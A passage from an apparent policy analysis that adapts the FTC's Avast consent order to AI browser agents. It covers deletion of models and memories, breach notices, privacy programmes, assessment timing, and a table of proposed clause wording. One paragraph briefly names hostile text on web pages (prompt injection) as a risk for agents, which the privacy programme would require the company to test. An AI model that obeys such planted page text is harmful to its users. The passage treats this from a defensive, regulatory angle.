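A better clause would cover memories, profiles and every model trained on the wrongly sold data. It could also require the company to keep what it learns from users in a separate component that it can delete. Deletion would make the assistant less capable, at least until the company rebuilt the component. Users might also lose memories they valued, but the company could let them save a copy on their own devices before erasing its own.

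Avast also had to tell people what it had done. Within 28 days, it had to link to a prescribed notice on the Avast and AVG websites, display a notification in the products concerned, and email users whose addresses it had. The email had to carry the subject line "Notice of FTC Settlement" and contain nothing but the notice, so Avast could not hide it in a product announcement.

The same notice requirement would work reasonably well for a browser's current users. But Avast's notice described the sales only in general terms, without listing the buyers or the data they had received about each reader. An AI browser company could name the buyers and, if it still had the records, summarize what they had received about each user. That summary would be sensitive, so users should have to sign in to read it. The browser should also display the notice directly to the person, because an agent that sorts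 their email might archive it unread.

Notifying people who had written to the user would be much harder. The company might have to search the user's inbox for their addresses, processing more of their data to tell them about the earlier misuse. A public notice and a way to ask for deletion without opening an account seem better, though many of these people would never hear about either.

### The privacy programme and its assessors

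The privacy programme also protects Covered Information, which includes more than web addresses. The company must assess risks every year, test its safeguards and report to its board. For an agent, those risks would include hostile text on web pages. Gen says Neo already defends against such text, and the programme would require the company to test that defence. The clause helps less in cases like Matt Robb's, because Muse had his permission and the order mostly addresses unauthorised disclosure.

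Some of the required safeguards apply only to browsing information. One requires the company to de-identify it, which wouldn't work for an inbox that the assistant has to answer. Another requires a record of why each product collects browsing information, which would restrain an AI company only if it had to define its purposes narrowly.

Limits on storage would protect users more than de-identification would. Norton says that Norton Family Assistant, an AI agent that connects to parents' email, calendars and school portals, keeps content from those services for 30 days. It doesn't store content from websites it visits at the user's direction. By contrast, Norton Private Browser, an older product, keeps a "subset of URLs and referrers" for 36 months for security purposes.

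An order could require the provider to delete page contents from its servers when a task ends, unless the user saves them. This would interrupt tasks that last several days and make errors harder to investigate. It could also break Neo's search feature, which lets people find anything they have browsed or discussed by describing it. Keeping the search index on the user's device would avoid most of the problem, although people might lose it when they change computers.

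A design rule could also require browsers to make it obvious when the AI is reading. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* describes an optional AI mode that learns how someone uses the web, and a classic Firefox window they can return to at any time. Someone could read medical results in the classic window and plan a holiday in the AI mode. But Norton built AI throughout Neo, and requiring a separate mode would remove much of the unprompted help that Gen advertises.

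Outside assessments would come too slowly. The initial assessment covers the order's first 180 days, and each later one covers two years. Avast's first two-year period runs from late December 2024 to late December 2026, and the assessor then has 60 days to finish. During that period, Neo went from early access to a worldwide release and then gained an agentic assistant. An assessor on this timetable might first examine the assistant nine months after users got it. Avast must also send the initial assessment to the FTC, but it keeps the later ones and supplies them only on request.

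The annual certification is more frequent but contains little. In 2026 Li certified that the privacy programme complied in all material respects, and that the companies had corrected or disclosed to the FTC any material noncompliance they knew of. A company could fix a serious violation and truthfully sign the same statement without telling the public about the violation. The certification could instead list the products it covers and briefly describe any violation the company has corrected. Some companies might look less hard for violations if they had to publish them, so the FTC would need to treat prompt self-reporting leniently.

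An order could require an assessment before a company releases a new kind of access, such as letting an assistant read email or act in a bank account, much as Upromise needs certification before it offers another toolbar. The delay to useful features would be tolerable if the requirement covered only major changes and exempted urgent security fixes. The FTC can also investigate without waiting for an assessor. The order lets its staff pose as consumers, so they could plant a fake medical letter themselves and watch for related adverts.

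### Possible wording

| Clause | Effect on an agent | Gap | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and products covered | Binds the Avast companies, with the strictest rule for Avast products | A browser from another company in the group | "Includes any browser or agent of an affiliate that uses a Respondent's data, software or staff" |
| Ban on selling browsing data for advertising | Stops the sale of web addresses, searches and form entries | Page text, screenshots, files and many inferences | "Includes the contents of pages, messages, files and screens, users' prompts, and anything inferred from them" |
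| Consent for non-Avast products | Allows sale after a clear, separate agreement | Messages from people who never agreed | "A user's consent does not permit the sale of other people's messages" |
| Consent for use in advertising | Restricts some targeted advertising | The maker's own offers, joint products and prices | "Must not use this information to choose, rank or price products, except to fulfil a user's request or warn of a security threat" |
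| Model training (no clause) | None | Training on anything the agent reads | "No training without separate consent, except to detect fraud or security threats after removing identifiers" |
| Service providers | Allows a model provider to process data for the maker | A provider that keeps or trains on prompts | "The provider must not train on the data and must delete them promptly; Respondents must test deletion" |
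| Misrepresentation | Makes false privacy claims punishable | Silence, and promises the maker later withdraws | "A new use applies only to data collected after the change, unless the user consents" |
| Deletion | Removes data and models from the business that sold the data | Memories, profiles and the company's other models | "Delete all memories, profiles and model components derived from the data, after offering users a copy of their memories" |
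| Notice | Tells users about past sales | What each buyer received, and people who wrote to the user | "Name the buyers, let users see what was sold, and accept deletion requests from people without accounts" |
| Privacy programme | Requires safeguards and regular tests | Vague purposes and long storage of page contents | "Delete page contents from servers when the task ends, unless the user saves them" |
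| Outside assessments | Tests the programme every two years | Features released between assessments | "Assess any major new form of access before release, except urgent security fixes" |
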